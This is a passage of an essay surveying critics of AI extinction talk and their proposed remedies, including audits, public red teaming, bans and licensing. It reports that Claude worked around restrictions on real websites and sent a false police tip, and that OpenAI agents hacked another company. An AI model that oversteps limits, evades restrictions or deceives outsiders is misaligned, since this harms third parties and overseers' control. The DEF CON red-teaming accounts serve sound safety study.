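Gebru also accuses AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. She told Democracy Now! that their leaders lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) calls the executives' apocalyptic talk misdirection, because they present themselves as passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. Rumman Chowdhury calls part of this "moral outsourcing", in which people who speak of AI as if it made its own choices shift responsibility from the companies to the product.

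*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and rapid development then made more people worry. It also accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation can draw attention away from current harms.

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harms. Their opposition fits Gebru's claim that companies want to avoid liability, but it fits less well with the charge that existential-risk framing serves them, because that framing had led to a bill they did not want.

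In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support international tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signers include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. A slowdown would probably cost many of them money, although one that bound every company would also protect the current leaders from rivals. A speaker's motive doesn't show whether a warning is true.

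The charge about ideology comes from Gebru and Torres, whose paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Émile Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement. The acronym stands for seven overlapping schools of thought:

| Name | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human biological limits |
| Extropianism | A libertarian form of transhumanism from around 1990 |
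| Singularitarianism | Machine intelligence will soon bring about a sudden transformation |
| Cosmism | Humans and machines should merge and spread through space |
| Rationalism | An online community devoted to better reasoning, much of it about AI |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good they can |
| Longtermism | Protecting the distant future is a key moral priority |

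Gebru and Torres trace this bundle to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, partly through early transhumanists who were eugenicists. They argue that the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, has kept the racism, ableism and other prejudices of eugenics. They say the AGI movement's leaders harm marginalized groups and centralize power while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

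Critics of the paper call this guilt by association. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object that it treats rival philosophies as one movement and overlooks transhumanists on the left (*Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, 2023). Globaia, which made a guide to the paper, defends it by noting that the claim is about the ideas driving the race to AGI, not about everyone who holds one of them. The history helps explain who founded and funded some AI companies, but it does not show that those people's fears are false. Others with no evident tie to these philosophies, including Senator Bernie Sanders, share those fears.

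Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that engineers can test a system with a defined purpose against that purpose but can't properly test an undefined system meant to do everything (the Center for Genetics and Society reprints this part of the paper's abstract). Developers test general models for particular dangers, such as help with weapons, but they can't list in advance everything such a model might do. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI, and many people who fear extinction want much the same thing.

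### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish between invention (new methods), innovation (new products) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). In an example from the online law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Invention can move quickly, but diffusion takes decades because people have to learn new habits and companies have to reorganize and satisfy regulators.

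Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society has many chances to intervene because AI does good or harm when people deploy it. They think people can keep control of advanced AI without a scientific breakthrough in making it share human goals. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They favor resilience, the capacity of institutions to absorb and recover from harm.

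Radiology supports their view of the pace of adoption. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%, according to Prospect. Another of their examples supports that view less well. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a product change can remove some barriers quickly.

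The writer Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. He considers this kind of self-improvement the main point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better software cannot remove bottlenecks outside the software. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* raises a different objection, that AI's effects could arrive gradually without AI resembling past technologies or being as easy to control.

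The slow diffusion argument works better for jobs than for accidents and misuse. A hospital has to change its procedures before it benefits from AI, but a criminal or a malfunctioning agent can do damage without any such change. Barrett recounts that in July 2026, autonomous agents that OpenAI had created hacked into another company's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening defenses, but this will help only if defenders move as fast as attackers.

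They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. In mid-2026 Alexander called this prediction a "great test case" in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and reported that forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning that summer's Metaculus Cup, an open contest. In September AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). But a team of ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The prediction has held so far, but the trend is against it, since the professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

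Narayanan and Kapoor have since given self-improvement more attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit that will measure progress toward self-improvement, and said that expert reviewers had rejected the papers AI agents produced in an early test. They also criticized people who treat protecting existing jobs and institutions from AI as a goal in itself, which puts them at odds with some labor advocates. Audrey Watters, a critic of technology in schools, objects to their position from the other side in her talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

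### Where the camps meet

On autonomous agents, some of the critics hold views close to those of people who fear losing control of AI. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli rank systems by how much control users give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At the highest, the model writes and runs new code without human limits. They argue that the risk to people grows with each step, and cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Officers averted disaster by checking other warning systems. The argument applies to any system that could make a mistake nobody is in a position to stop, whether or not it is superintelligent.

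In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Some of these actions took place during tests, which supports Gebru and Torres's point that a general system is hard to test safely.

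Narayanan and Kapoor found common ground with the *AI 2027* team in a joint piece that the AI Futures Project posted in November 2025. They agreed that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret, rapid burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to society and politics can make other existential risks worse. Experts also worry about risks from both sides of the debate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks that most concerned them over the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power, at 23.5%.

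Campaigners have begun to combine the two causes. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future called for strict regulation to address the harm companies have already done and to prevent future harm. Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as do the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the federation that Liz Shuler heads.

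The best-known critics have not been prominent in the largest campaigns about extinction. An October 2025 statement, whose most prominent signers included Hinton, Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among its supporters, none of whom is a critic in the sense used here.

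## The rules and remedies they propose

The critics' proposals mostly concern systems that companies and governments already use. Raji and Chowdhury want outsiders to test these systems, while Nelson, Buolamwini and Chander want legal rights and bans on some uses. Kak, Khan, Whittaker and the labor organizers want to change who controls the technology.

### Audits and testing

An *algorithmic audit* tests an AI system, or the process behind it, against a stated standard. Most proposed laws leave this to the company or a consultant it hires. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared such arrangements with audits in finance, medicine and environmental protection. They argue that an auditor the company chooses, pays and restricts may do little more than the company would by checking itself. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately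 when a central fund, rather than the firms they inspected, paid them. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of just one of its assessments, and required readers of the report to sign a confidentiality agreement.

Raji and her colleagues want a regulator or accreditation body to choose auditors, or a central fund to pay them. An oversight board would set rules to keep auditors independent, as one has done for US financial auditors since the Enron scandal. Auditors would get access to the systems they examine, if necessary through an interface that lets them run tests without seeing the model itself. They would also get some legal protection, which they now lack. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising. A national database would collect reports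 of harm to show auditors where to look, and a public register would hold at least a summary of every audit. Raji and her colleagues leave open whether these measures should come through legislation, regulation or self-regulation. The measures could be expensive, since public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules that followed Enron. The database could also miss harms in poor neighborhoods, where people are less likely to file complaints.

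The best evidence that outside audits improve products comes from Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019). In August 2018 they repeated the *Gender Shades* test on systems from the three companies it had named, all of which had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named. The table gives the percentage of people each system misclassified.

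| System | Named in first audit | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

The comparison suggests that public embarrassment works, but it is not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so those two companies may have been improving too. The named companies also knew what kind of test to prepare for. Even then, IBM's system still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), Raji and Buolamwini wrote that they still found it difficult to turn audits into corporate accountability.

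Rumman Chowdhury's approach is to open *red teaming* to the public, which means letting people deliberately try to make an AI system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, 2,244 people sent more than 165,000 messages to models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each contestant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organizers found the chatbots rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses*, but getting them to state falsehoods was much easier. Judges accepted 76% of the submitted attempts to produce bad mathematics and 61% of those to produce false geography.

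These percentages do not measure how often ordinary users encounter such errors, because contestants were trying to cause them and chose which conversations to submit. The companies took part voluntarily and had no duty to fix what the contestants found. In late 2024 Chowdhury's organization, Humane Intelligence, worked with Singapore's government on an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tested models for cultural bias, partly in their own languages. A British or American test team would probably miss much of that bias.

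The AI Village, which helped run the 2023 contest, changed the format for DEF CON 2024. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), participants had to demonstrate systematic flaws instead of finding one-off prompts. *To Err is AI* (2024), an account of that event, argues that outsiders do too little of this testing because they lack legal protection and a proper channel for reporting flaws, which is also Raji's complaint.

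### New York's test of mandatory audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants the tool selects) divided by the rate for the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

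Few employers have published audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audits and 13 notices. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had located 116 audits, some after months of searching. Those audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test. They also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, while an unfavorable audit could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more. This may explain why nearly all the audits Wright and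 colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8.

Even a favorable audit can mislead if applicants leave out their sex or race. Suppose the tool in the example above also rejected 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women, the tool advanced 40 of 120 women, and the true ratio is 0.67 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could hide such violations in many of the published audits.

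The city did little to check whether employers complied with its AI hiring law. According to a December 2025 report by the state comptroller, summarized in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 in the same set. Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. A few employers did stop using AI hiring tools altogether because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

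Local Law 144 lacks most of what Raji recommends, including a regulator who chooses the auditors and a central register, so its failure is stronger evidence against weak mandates than against audits themselves. But employers lobbied to narrow the law's definition of a hiring tool, and they would have the same reason to weaken a better law. Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible agency has gained money, staff and a data-analysis unit under Sam Levine, who directed consumer protection for Lina Khan at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

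### Rights and bans

Alondra Nelson's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights starts from what people are owed instead of how a system performs. It sets out five principles:

1. Automated systems should be safe and effective.
2. They should not discriminate.
3. People should have control over how systems use their data.
4. People should know when a system is affecting them, and why it reached its result.
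5. Where appropriate, people should be able to opt out and deal with a human.

The Blueprint was not binding, but in 2024 the Biden administration turned parts of it into rules for federal agencies, which had to test AI that affected people's rights and stop using it if it fell short. President Trump revoked the order behind those rules in January 2025. His budget office replaced the rules that April but kept requiring testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses, so some of Nelson's approach still applies to the government, though not to private companies.

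Joy Buolamwini has campaigned for stricter limits on face recognition. San Francisco banned city agencies from using it in 2019, and Boston did the same in 2020. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the general face-recognition business and Amazon announced a moratorium on police use of its system. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to US police and would not do so until a national law was in place. In 2022, the Internal Revenue Service dropped a plan to make taxpayers scan their faces after objections from Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and members of Congress. But Virginia and New Orleans relaxed their restrictions on police use that year, and police can buy the technology from other suppliers.

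Buolamwini has also supported regulation short of a ban. According to the Algorithmic Justice League, she and three other researchers, including Erik Learned-Miller, proposed a federal office modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The office would sort uses of face recognition by risk, so that unlocking a phone and searching a crowd for suspects would face different rules.

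In Europe, Sarah Chander and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, pressed for bans on face recognition in public places, predictive policing, emotion recognition and several uses of AI in migration control. They won part of what they wanted in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025:

| What Article 5 forbids | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
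| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Only if they distort behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | Same requirement of harm |
| Social scoring | Only if it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | None |
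| Inferring emotions at work or in schools | Medical and safety uses |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Labeling of lawfully obtained datasets, and some police uses |
| Live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats to life or of terrorism, and suspects in listed serious crimes |

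Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority before using live face recognition, and national law must permit it. The Act does not cover military or national security uses, and it lets police search recorded footage under looser conditions. It also lets border authorities use emotion recognition, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. EDRi considers these gaps serious because migrants and people under police suspicion have the least power to challenge a mistake.

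The Act requires risk management, good data, documentation and human oversight for *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess loans. These duties were due in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they were postponed partly because technical standards were not ready, and the new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The amendments also extended the Act's bans to intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains.

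### Changing who has power

"Artificial Power", a 2025 AI Now Institute report by Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, argues that checking AI systems one at a time leaves the industry's power intact. It recommends a "zero trust" agenda, in which governments would set clear prohibitions and companies would have to prove their products safe instead of leaving the public to prove harm. Kak and her colleagues also want limits on companies that own several layers of the AI business, such as cloud services and models, and they see unions as one of the few groups with enough leverage to resist.

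As chair of the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, Khan tried to do some of this with laws that predate modern AI. In December 2023 the agency barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after the chain's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It had earlier made the company formerly called Weight Watchers delete algorithms built with data collected illegally from children. Deletion takes away what the company gained, whereas the company might treat a fine as a cost of business.

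Khan's successors undid some of her work and continued some of it. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. The agency still pursues companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, and her monopoly case against Amazon continued after she left. A judge rejected the agency's case against Meta in November 2025, which shows how slow and uncertain it is to challenge large companies in court. Levine is now applying Khan's approach in New York. The city council has passed a ban on personalized pricing, and a bill from November 2026 would let his agency challenge unconscionable practices without a long rulemaking first, WilmerHale reports.

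Part of Whittaker's remedy is to build alternatives such as Signal, which collects very little data, carries no advertising and depends on donations, so it has no business reason to watch its users. She also wants operating systems to block AI agents from an app unless its developer allows them. But Signal still relies on Amazon's cloud service, and it went down when that service failed in October 2025. Whittaker explained that only a few companies can support a global service like Signal. A nonprofit can protect its users' messages, but it can't escape the dependence she criticizes without public investment or much stronger competition policy.

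Unions can bargain for limits on AI without waiting for new laws. After a strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which Hollywood studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they receive was made with it. The AFL-CIO, led by Liz Shuler, wants similar bargaining in other industries, along with laws that limit surveillance at work and automated decisions about discipline and firing. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to fire people.

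Content moderators have less bargaining power because the client can move the work elsewhere. Sama's layoffs in Nairobi, for example, followed the loss of a single contract. Moderators' unions from several countries formed an alliance in Nairobi in April 2025, and they want technology companies to impose the same conditions on all their contractors, including living wages, limits on exposure to violent material, and mental health care that continues after the job ends. Making the client legally responsible, as the Kenyan court did when it named Meta the moderators' primary employer, would also make it harder for the client to avoid these costs by changing suppliers.

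### Where they disagree

Kak and her colleagues at AI Now argue that passing a narrow audit can let a company present itself as responsible while its product spreads. Raji and colleagues, who support audits, give the example of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The main objection to Clearview was that it had taken people's photographs without permission, and even an accurate audit can't settle whether anyone should use a system. *Actionable Auditing* and Local Law 144 suggest that the outcome also depends on who controls the audit. Buolamwini and Gebru chose their targets and published every result, while New York's employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

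The main argument for bans is that they let a society refuse a system, whereas risk management assumes the system will be used and tries to make it safer. Bans are also easier to check than a duty to reduce risk, at least when they have few exceptions. But a ban can also block good uses, such as finding a kidnapped child. Legislators then add exceptions, which give the police explicit permission for those uses. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the AI Act from the opposite side, arguing that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only buys time. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience than restrict the technology.

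Privacy and fairness can also conflict, because auditors need to know applicants' race or sex to measure bias, but privacy law limits collecting that data. The Digital Omnibus widened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This helps the auditors Raji wants, but it also creates more of the sensitive data that Whittaker doesn't want companies to hold.

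In the United States, the federal government could also block such rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considers too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat matters to the critics because many of their binding victories in the United States are state or local.

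The critics also disagree about licensing, which would require companies to get government permission before releasing a system. Sam Altman proposed it to the Senate in 2023, and AI Now warned that large companies would help write the rules and could afford to comply when smaller rivals could not. Narayanan and Kapoor object that licensing would concentrate AI in fewer hands. But Buolamwini's proposed office for face recognition borrows from the FDA, which approves new drugs before they are sold, and AI Now's demand that companies prove safety first would also require someone to judge the proof.

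The US government now has something close to licensing for the most advanced AI models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to these models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

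Anthropic's case shows that a licensing system can hurt a large company, though a delay of several weeks would be harder for a startup to survive. The arrangement gives government testers the kind of access that Raji wants for independent auditors, but it lacks the public register of results she proposes. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials apply the same standard to every company or test for discrimination.
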